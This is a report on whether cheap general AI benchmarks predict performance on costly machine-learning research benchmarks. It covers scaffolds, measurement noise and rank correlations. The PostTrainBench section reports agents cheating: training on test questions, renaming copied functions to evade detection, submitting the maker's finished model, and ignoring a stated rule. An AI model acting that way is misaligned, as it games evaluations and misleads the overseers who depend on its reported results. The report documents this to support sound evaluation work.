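# Do general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks predict how well AI does machine learning research?

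## Background: two kinds of test and three kinds of prediction

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and is the usual way to compare artificial intelligence models. Most well-known benchmarks consist of short questions about science, mathematics or code, and running a model on one can cost as little as a couple of dollars. In a newer and far more expensive kind, the model gets a computer and a machine learning research task, such as training another model or reproducing a published paper's results. People who follow AI progress care a lot about the expensive kind because an AI that can do machine learning research can help build its own successors. Because these tests cost so much, researchers have tried to predict their results from the cheap ones.

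### General tests

A general test, also known as a static benchmark, consists of short, self-contained questions that a model answers without acting in an environment. The classic example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compiled from practice exams and other free sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its test set has 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. In the original set-up, the model did not have to write an answer. The evaluators checked what probability it gave to each of the letters A to D and took the most likely one as its answer. The score is the percentage of right answers, so guessing earns about 25%. The largest GPT-3 model of 2020 scored 43.9%, and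 Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

Several of the strongest models have since passed 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The last few points may not be worth pursuing, because *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of part of the test that found a non-negligible share of faulty questions.

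GPQA Diamond is much harder and much smaller. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in the full GPQA set. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps the 198 that both expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The non-experts could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they scored only 34% on the full set, against 65% for experts. Scoring is automatic, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these tests, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. This probably explains why the small model Mistral 7B scored 13%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

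GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA Diamond came out. By September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models, and the top three scores on its *GPQA Diamond* page were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. The test has 198 questions, so the 0.75-point gap between first and third place on the Vals AI list amounts to about a question and a half. The standard error of a 95% score is about 1.5 points, twice that gap.

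Epoch AI's FrontierMath has 338 original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a small Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and scores one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. The model may run Python code while it works and use up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so FrontierMath is a borderline case of a general test. This report still counts it as one because each problem is self-contained and only the final answer is scored.

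At its launch in late 2024 the best result was about 2%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account from one of the problem writers. In September 2026 the announcement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score on Tier 4, the hardest section, as 98%. (Scores from before June 2026 are not quite comparable with later ones: that month Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems.)

So all three tests are saturated at the end of 2026. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. They call it stagnation when the top models' scores bunch together well below the ceiling. FrontierMath had a similar problem in its first months, when nearly every model scored between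 0 and 2%. In either case, the test is of little use as a predictor. For example, two models that both score 95% on GPQA Diamond might still differ greatly in research ability.

### Agent tests and research tests

In an agent test, the model works over many steps with tools, such as a command line and a set of files. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to decide what to do next. This repeats until the model submits a result or runs out of time, steps or tokens. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the model must fix a reported bug in a real software project, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

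The loop requires abilities that a one-shot question hardly tests. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) sorted four agent tests and 19 general tests by the skills that each demands. For example, the agent test SWE-bench Verified requires error recovery, which means noticing that a step has failed and trying something else, but only two of the 19 general tests do. Every test on their list requires instruction following, though, and nearly every one requires reasoning. This overlap makes it plausible that general tests can predict performance on agent tests.

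A research test is an agent test whose tasks come from machine learning research. In an invented but fairly typical task, the agent gets a small language model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on school mathematics problems that the agent cannot see. It has to find or write training data and start a training run. Forty minutes in, the run crashes because it is out of memory, and the agent must decide whether to fix it or try a less demanding method. When time is up, the agent submits its best version of the model, and the grader runs that version on the hidden problems.

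Feedback in such a task is slow and uses computing time, so it matters a lot which experiments the researcher chooses to run. There may also be no right answer and no natural maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can improve other models by further training, remains useful even after an AI system matches the human baseline, because scores can still go higher. Performance on such tasks could still be closely related to GPQA scores, but nobody should assume that it is. Epoch AI cautions that a perfect score on GPQA Diamond would not by itself mean that a model could replace a scientist.

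An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Because scaffolds affect scores, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives coding scores for pairs of model and scaffold, such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex or Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

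Elicitation is the wider effort to get a model's best performance, through scaffold, prompts and computing time. It can affect scores even on a general test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that solved 23 of 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time, with its own tools and no limit on tokens. When OpenAI's FrontierMath results differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page listed a stronger scaffold, more computing time and a different subset of problems among the possible reasons. A rule that predicts agent scores from general scores therefore applies to a particular scaffold and budget, even if these are not stated.

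### Why a substitute would be useful

Song and colleagues estimated the cost of running both kinds of test on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An MMLU question cost $0.006 and a GPQA question $0.009, while one agent attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task cost $1.19, about as much as 130 GPQA questions. At those rates, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once would cost roughly $600, compared with less than $2 for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

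The time required differs about as much. A general question usually takes one call to the model, which lasts seconds or at most some minutes. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary computer, and that its predecessor takes about 75.

Research tests cost even more, because the agent's experiments also need computing time. In the invented task above, ten hours on a graphics processor at an assumed rent of $3 an hour would cost $30, excluding the agent's own tokens. That is more than the price of 3,000 GPQA questions. Results vary from run to run, so a careful evaluator would want several attempts.

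Besides saving money, prediction can help with safety. Evaluations help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) names autonomous research as one of the areas where they inform such decisions. A developer would like to know about a dangerous ability early, perhaps while the model is still in training and can answer questions but cannot yet use tools reliably. Developers also cannot test models that do not exist yet, so they can only predict what next year's models will be able to do.

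### Order, score and date

"Predicting research ability" can mean at least three things. A general test might predict how models rank on a research test, what score a given model will get, or when some model will first reach a certain level. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Song and colleagues separate the first two, using one formula to estimate a model's score and another to pick the stronger of two models.

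Suppose someone has studied older models and come up with a simple rule: the research score is the general score minus 40. Five hypothetical new models then take both tests.

| Model | General score | Predicted research score | Actual research score | Size of miss | Rank on general test | Rank on research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
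| C | 70 | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The order is perfect and the scores are terrible. Model D was supposed to get 40 and got 12.

Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient, written ρ) captures only the order. For each model, take its rank on one test, subtract its rank on the other, and call the difference d. With n models and no ties,

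ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Every d in the table is zero, so ρ = 1, the highest possible value. If model D scored 5 on the research test instead, it would fall behind C. C and D would each be one place out, the sum of d² would be 2, and ρ would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A complete reversal of the order would give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. With so few models, though, a high value can easily be luck, because five of the 120 ways to order five models give 0.9 or more.

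Two other measures give the size of the misses. Mean absolute error is their average, here (8 + 16 + 23 + 28 + 10)/5 = 17 points. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, here 18.6 points, and gives large misses more weight. Both are in the units of the test, so an error of four points is small if the models' scores range from 10 to 80 but makes the predictions useless if they range from 40 to 46.

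R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for. It is calculated by dividing the sum of the squared misses by the sum of the squared distances of the actual scores from their average, then subtracting the result from 1. The best straight line through the five actual scores, fitted after the results were known, has an R² of 0.73. The same formula gives −0.79 for the rule's predictions, which means that guessing the average research score, 13, for all five models would have been more accurate. So it matters whether an R² describes a line fitted to the same models' scores or predictions made before their results came in.

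Real models do not always rank as neatly as A to E. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower when the index includes only software engineering benchmarks (164 to 167).

The errors look different again when the rule is used to predict dates. Suppose the five invented models came out one year apart, starting with A. The rule predicted that D would be the first to reach a research score of 40, but E was the first, a year later. D's miss of 28 points is large, but research scores rose by 28 points in the following year, so the predicted date was only one year early. The date errors are larger at the bottom of the scale, where progress was slow. The rule predicted that A would reach 10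 points, but the first model to do so was D, three years later.

A forecast of a future date also requires estimating how fast general scores will rise, and people have done this badly. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that when FrontierMath launched, the feeling was that machines would not get past 5% for years, but they reached 10 to 25% within months. *AI co-mathematician* quotes Epoch AI's later description of some Tier 4 problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". The 98% score came in September 2026.

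Any such rule, whether it predicts order, score or date, can fit the models used to build it and fail on the next one. The usual safeguard is to fit the rule without some of the models, called held-out models, and then test it on them. Holding out the newest models is a harder test than holding out a few at random, because the newest may work in a new way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports a test of the harder kind, in which each method had to predict the abilities of one half-year's models from those of the half-year before. The best method used another AI as a judge to compare how models had reached their correct answers on saturated questions. It cut the squared error about fivefold for models from late 2025 and early 2026. But when the researchers applied it to early 2025, with judges from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which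 work through a problem at length before they answer.

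## Choosing the research test to be predicted

Anyone fitting such a rule must first decide what it should predict. Machine learning research includes many kinds of work, and six widely used tests cover different parts of it. MLE-bench and RE-Bench test engineering. PaperBench and CORE-Bench test whether an agent can reproduce published results. AIRS-Bench and PostTrainBench give the agent a goal and leave it to find a method, which is closer to running a small research project.

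| Test | Tasks | Limit per attempt | Score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | 24 hours, one A10 | Share of competitions with a medal | Past human entrants |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours, several H100s on some tasks | 0 = starting solution, 1 = expert's solution | 61 experts |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | 12 hours, one A10 | Weighted share of requirements met | PhD-level researchers, on a few papers |
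| CORE-Bench | 270, from 90 papers | $4 of model use in the original study | Share of tasks with every answer right | None |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | 24 hours, one H200 | 0 = worst agent, 1 = best published result | Best published result |
| PostTrainBench | 28 | 10 hours, one H100 | Weighted average score of the models that the agent trains | Makers' own trained versions |

(The A10, H100 and H200 are graphics processors from Nvidia. The A10 is much the weakest.)

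### Engineering

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built MLE-bench in 2024 from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. An AI agent gets the training data and unlabelled test cases, writes and runs its own training code, and submits its predictions for the test cases. The grader scores them with the competition's own metric and finds where that score would have ranked among the human entrants. In a competition with 1,000 teams or more, the top 10% get at least a bronze medal.

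The best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that better scaffolds had raised the record to as much as 47% by 2025. A news roundup, *Agentic & self-improvement advances*, lists the system ML-Master 2.0 at 56.44%, without a date, and newer systems may well have passed it.

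A medal is less impressive than it sounds because many of the human entrants competed years ago with worse tools. There is also some doubt about how much research the test involves. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the test's tasks depend more on handling data than on designing models.

RE-Bench is closer to the daily work of an AI company. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published it in November 2024. In one task, the agent must speed up a low-level program that runs on a graphics processor. In another, it must run small training experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger one. The agent starts from a working but weak solution. It scores 0 if it makes no progress, 1 if it matches a solution that an expert prepared in advance, and above 1 if it beats that solution.

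METR's human comparison for RE-Bench is unusually good because 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. Any claim of "human level" performance on RE-Bench should therefore state the time allowed. These results come from models that are now two years old. METR has since merged the tasks into the larger suite it uses to measure time horizons (the length of task a model can complete), and newer models' results mostly appear there. Researchers have also used simple benchmarks to forecast RE-Bench scores.

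### Replication

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can read a machine learning paper and reproduce its main results from scratch, without using the original authors' code. Each paper has a rubric, written with its authors' help, that splits the work into small requirements, such as that the code implements a certain loss function or that a certain method performs best in the final results. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. A language model marks each one as met or not, and the score is the weighted share that the agent met.

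The best agent in PaperBench's main comparison, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, researchers who had or were working towards PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Developers still use PaperBench, but sometimes only part of it. OpenAI's December 2025 system card (safety report) for GPT-5.2-Codex has sections for "PaperBench-10" and "MLE-bench-30", versions with 10 papers and 30 competitions. Scores from these shorter versions are not directly comparable with scores from the full tests.

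CORE-Bench requires much less of the agent. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University took 90 papers with public code and data and made three tasks of increasing difficulty from each. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code and data but no instructions for running them. It must install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy. The agent needs no research ideas, and some of the papers come from medicine and the social sciences, so CORE-Bench is a test of machine learning research only in a loose sense.

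CORE-Bench is nearly solved. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of its hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 running in the Claude Code scaffold solved 78%, or 95% after the Princeton team corrected grading errors by hand.

### Running research

AIRS-Bench takes its 20 tasks from published papers, in fields from language modelling to bioinformatics. For each task, the agent gets a problem, training data, test inputs and a metric, but no starting code, and submits predictions for the test inputs (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Research Preference Models*).

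Since the tasks use different metrics, the benchmark converts each result to a common scale. Let s be the agent's result and s_opt the best result that is possible in principle, such as an accuracy of 1. Then

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

normalised score = (φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst)),

where "worst" is the lowest result of any agent tested. Suppose the worst agent has an accuracy of 0.50, the best published result is 0.95 and a new agent gets 0.90. The three values of φ are 0.30, 1.30 and 1.00, so the agent scores (1.00 − 0.30)/(1.30 − 0.30) = 0.70. On a plain linear scale it would have scored 0.89. The logarithm gives the same credit for every halving of the remaining error, which seems fair, because the last few points of accuracy are usually the hardest to get. A failed submission scores 0, and an agent that beats the published result scores more than 1.

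In August 2026 Foster and colleagues reported an average of 0.729 over the 20 tasks, using the fairly small open model Qwen3.6-27B. Their agents also set records on two of the tasks.

PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. In each of its 28 tasks, the agent gets one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and tries to improve its score on one of seven benchmarks. The agent can use the internet and any training method. The benchmarks include GPQA and other general tests, but the GPQA score in PostTrainBench is the small model's, not the agent's own.

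Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks by weighting each by the inverse of the gap in scores between the base models and their makers' own post-trained versions. The gap is 83.5 points on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and 27.5 points on AIME 2025, a test of competition mathematics. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained on BFCL.

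With these weights, the base models score 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. The official versions are a demanding human reference because their makers had expert teams and far more computing time than the agent. They are also lenient in that the makers wanted good all-round assistants, whereas the agent trains a model for a single exam. A lower reference is the 18.1% that base models score when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

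The best result in the March 2026 paper was 23.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* reported 29.95% for a small model trained specifically for this kind of work, compared with 29.52% for GLM-5.2 and 27.80% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models existed by then, so the record is probably higher.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one attempt, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the base model Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a benchmark on writing short Python functions.

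The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock (9 hours 59 minutes left) and tested the untrained model on 20 problems, of which the model got none right. The agent then searched the web for a suitable set of programming exercises and wrote a training script. Because the rules forbid training on the test questions, it filtered out any exercise that defined one of more than 70 functions named in HumanEval.

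It then started training on all 203,178 examples, with two passes through the data. The run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and had another nine hours to go. A careful researcher would have seen within minutes that it could not finish in time.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained on them for one pass. This time training finished, but the evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra file because it also handles images, and downloaded it. The model then scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started another round of training with up to 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%, and copied that version into the submission folder. The whole run took 104 turns, 9 hours and 20 minutes, and $4.62 of model use.

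Very little of that work resembles answering a GPQA question. The agent needed to know what to do, but it lost more than half its time because it failed to estimate how long a job would take.

After a run ends, a second AI agent, GPT-5.1 Codex in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, checks for cheating. It reads the code that the first agent left behind and judges whether that agent trained on benchmark questions and whether it used a forbidden model, for instance by submitting the maker's finished version as its own work. For training on benchmark questions, the judge's instructions list unclear cases as disallowed. If the judge finds either kind of cheating, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

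Agents have broken the rules in several ways that the judge is meant to catch. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to GPQA. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model it was supposed to train. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

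The skill that separates good agents from bad ones on this test seems to be changing. In the March paper, many runs by Qwen3 Max stopped early without a valid model to submit. By August, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had examined 1,338 runs by frontier agents, with an average of 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations in each. It found that the agents reliably carried out the strategies they chose, and that execution was not their main constraint. Rank and colleagues had expected that getting to about 30% would be relatively easy, because base models often fail only because their answers are in the wrong format, and that getting to 50% and beyond would probably take harder methods, perhaps new ones. If so, a rule fitted to scores below 30% mostly predicts which agents can carry out a standard recipe, and it might not work for higher scores.

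### The score belongs to model and scaffold together

Rank and colleagues ran three models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies.

| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as 20.2%.) In OpenCode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did hardly better than no training at all. The model has one GPQA score, regardless of scaffold, so no rule based on GPQA alone could come within six points of both results.

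The three models also rank in the opposite order, so the rank correlation between the two versions of the test is −1. I would not read much into this reversal, because there are only three models, their scores in the makers' scaffolds are close together, and the OpenCode scores come from single runs. The 12-point drop is harder to explain by chance.

PaperBench shows the same thing with larger gaps between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 by 21.0% to 13.2% with the basic scaffold. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that stops the agent from finishing early and pushes it to work in small steps. With that scaffold, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 24.4% to 16.1%.

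The scaffold sometimes affects which experiments the agent runs. In the AIRS-Bench study by Foster and colleagues, the ordinary scaffold scored 0.684. When they had the agent draft 15 candidate programs at a time and the same Qwen model pick the most promising one to run, the score rose to 0.711. Letting the model also run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. Both modified scaffolds matched the ordinary scaffold's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

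In other cases the scaffold only keeps information that the model would otherwise lose. For example, Buntz (2026) reports in *Research & Development World* that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games came from an adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls.

Scores also depend on the reasoning effort and time limit. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% at high effort, where it used 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, however, scored better on average at medium effort than at high. The time limit also affects models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

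### How noise lowers a correlation

Even with the model, scaffold and settings fixed, results differ from run to run. On PostTrainBench, the standard deviation between complete runs was 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Scores on single benchmarks vary far more. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, about what would result from one run near 90% and two at the untrained level.

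Noise of this kind makes a general test look like a worse predictor than it is. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models, with luck making up the rest. If the luck on one test is unrelated to the luck on the other, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test).

Here r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, though noise weakens rank correlations in much the same way. The square root arises because a correlation divides how much two sets of scores vary together by the spread (standard deviation) of each set. Random noise widens the spreads but does not, on average, change how much the scores vary together.

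Suppose the true correlation between a general test and a research test is 0.90. The general test has hundreds of questions and a reliability of 0.95, while the research test has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation will be about 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.90 × 0.755 = 0.68. Most of the gap between 0.68 and a perfect correlation of 1 comes from measurement noise, but someone who saw only the 0.68 might conclude that research ability is largely separate from what the general test measures.

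The published spreads allow a rough estimate of the reliability of PostTrainBench. Ten of the agent configurations in the March paper have three runs each. The variance of their ten average scores is about 7.6, and the variance between runs of the same agent is about 6.4. Averaging three runs cuts the variance between runs to a third, or 2.1, which leaves about 5.4 for real differences between agents. The reliability is therefore 5.4/7.6, or about 0.72, for a three-run average and 5.4/(5.4 + 6.4), or about 0.46, for a single run. With a true correlation of 0.90 and the same general test as before, the observed correlation would be about 0.74 with three runs and about 0.6 with one.

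These figures are imprecise because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. They also apply only to these ten configurations, which scored between 13.8% and 23.2%. The paper's full list goes down to 7.2%, and the same noise matters less over that wider range.

Running the formula backwards, by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, gives an estimate of the true correlation. This can be useful, but the estimate can come out above 1 if the reliabilities are too low. The formula also fails when the errors on the two tests are related. For instance, if a developer tuned one model heavily for benchmarks of all kinds, both its scores might be too high, and the observed correlation could then be too high as well.

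### What to check before using a test as a target

Running each task more times reduces the noise within tasks, but not the error from the choice of tasks. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and a different seven might well favour different models. If an agent wins medals in half of all competitions, the choice of competitions gives its score a standard error of about 6 percentage points with the 75 in MLE-bench and about 9 points with 30. Even when a benchmark has many tasks, the score can depend heavily on a few of them. PostTrainBench has 28, but more than a third of Opus 4.6's improvement over the base models came from BFCL alone, despite its low weight.

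The number of runs per task should be known for every model and ideally the same for all of them. Foster and colleagues ran each AIRS-Bench task ten times and Kampa and colleagues ran each of theirs five times, but in the PostTrainBench paper some agents have three runs and others have one. Repeats are expensive, since ten runs of 20 tasks at 24 hours each take 4,800 hours on a graphics processor, or about $14,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Kampa and colleagues keep the cost down by limiting tasks to 40 to 120 minutes each, but an agent can hardly show much long-term planning in that time.

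Comparing results from different teams requires extra care. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in the March paper and 26.21% in the RSI-Dojo paper. That 6-point difference is larger than the gap between first and fifth place in the March paper.

Running every model in the same scaffold is the better way to compare the models themselves, although the scaffold may suit some of them badly. Results come closer to what each company can do when its models run in its own scaffold. Many published tables mix the two approaches. *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, compares Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode. Epoch AI takes its PostTrainBench results from the public leaderboard and shows the scaffold for each, so readers can at least separate the results by scaffold.

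The research test must also be hard enough that current models don't already score near the maximum, which rules out CORE-Bench. RE-Bench and AIRS-Bench are better in this respect because their scores can go above 1. A test can also fail to separate models that score near the bottom. GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking all scored between 7.2% and 7.5% on PostTrainBench, which is what the base models score without further training, so the test could not detect any real differences between the three.

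Cheating is the hardest problem to correct for, because it does not affect all models equally. The judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs and none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Each flagged run gets the base model's score, so a capable agent that cheats often can rank below a weaker one that does not. Undetected cheating inflates an agent's score, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may both miss cheating and flag legitimate runs. It therefore helps to check how many runs were flagged for each model and whether the ranking changes without them.

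## Comparing model rankings on general and research tests

The most direct way to check whether general tests predict research ability is to compare how the same models rank on both. Some benchmark papers do this, but often for very few models. Taking the published scores from a research test and looking up the same models on a general index can give a larger sample. The evidence so far suggests that models with clearly higher general scores nearly always do better research, but that the index is a poor predictor of which of two models with similar general scores will do better.

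### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do a small piece of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

When a language model reads a text, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates the hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

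hidden state ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

Here b is a constant, d_f is the direction for feature f, and z_f is how active that feature is. For any given token, z_f is zero for nearly all features. Many features correspond to something recognisable. For example, one might be active on Portuguese text and another on sentences about cats.

In each of the 20 tasks, the agent gets a concept and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Google's model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes short texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool, which either lists the most active features or measures how active the agent's chosen candidates are. If the concept is Portuguese text, for example, a careful agent will include controls such as an English text about Portugal, to rule out a feature that responds to the topic and not the language. The agent can take any number of steps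 before submitting one feature.

The grader compares that feature with one chosen by experts, and gives three scores:

- Activation rank is 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert), where r is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by how active they are on texts about the concept. If the expert's feature is 5th on average and the agent's is 20th, the score is 100 × 10/25 = 40.
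- Selectivity is 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that the feature is more active on a random text about the concept than on a random control text. A p of 0.95 gives 90, and a coin toss gives 0.
- Causal steering measures what happens when the grader adds the feature's direction to the hidden state while Gemma is writing. Another model, GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the output. The score is the gain over the better of two controls (no change and a random direction), as a percentage of 4.

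The overall score is the average of the three scores. The experts' features scored 85.56. Kimi K3 came first of the ten agents with 65.82, just ahead of Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Luna came last with 50.27. The best agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity (92.91 against 98.92) but not on steering (31.47 against 57.75).

Tan and colleagues then compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and agentic work. Only four of the ten agents had an index score at a comparable reasoning setting.

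| Model | Index (v4.2) | Overall | Selectivity | Activation rank | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 | 91.89 | 75.35 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 | 90.11 | 67.21 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 | 90.03 | 51.65 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 | 86.78 | 69.49 | 22.43 |
| Rank correlation with index | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall ranking matches the index except that Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap places, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.80. The paper calls this a strong correlation, but if the two tests were unrelated, a coefficient of 0.80 or more would still occur one time in six. Of the 24 ways to order four models, one matches the index and three differ only by swapping two adjacent models.

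Even a perfect match between the rankings would not have been statistically significant. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models as simulators of multi-agent worlds, points out that with four models the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.083 (2 in 24), above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The contrast between selectivity (1.00) and steering (0.40) is even less reliable. The perfect correlation for selectivity depends on Grok 4.6 beating Sol by 0.08 points, though each model's score varies by nearly a point from run to run. If those two models had swapped places, the coefficient would have been 0.80. On steering, the top three models are within 2.5 points of one another, with standard deviations between 2.0 and 3.4 points. General ability may help more with finding a selective feature than with finding one that steers the model, but we can't tell from these four models.

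There is better evidence, though not from research tasks, that a general index can predict most parts of an agent's work and miss one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared 17 models' teamwork scores with their scores on a later version of the same index. The ordinary correlation was 0.92 overall and between 0.75 and 0.95 for seven of the eight skills tested, but −0.34 for the eighth, handling conflict.

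Including the six agents missing from the SAEScientist-Bench comparison could easily have changed the result. One of them, Kimi K3, came first on the benchmark. In the October 2026 version of the index, it ranks ninth of the 17 models in the teamwork study, but ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. If it had been included and ranked third of five on the September index, the overall correlation would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.60.

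Two other missing agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with 158.6 and 158.3. On SAEScientist-Bench, where both ran in the Cursor scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 54.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 62.6.

### Post-training

PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models, allows a much larger comparison. The general scores in this comparison are ECI values that Epoch AI published in August 2026. The correlations in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

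ECI and the Artificial Analysis index both include some coding or agentic work, so neither consists purely of general tests. This probably matters little when the models differ widely. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the Artificial Analysis index and GPQA Diamond across 20 models.

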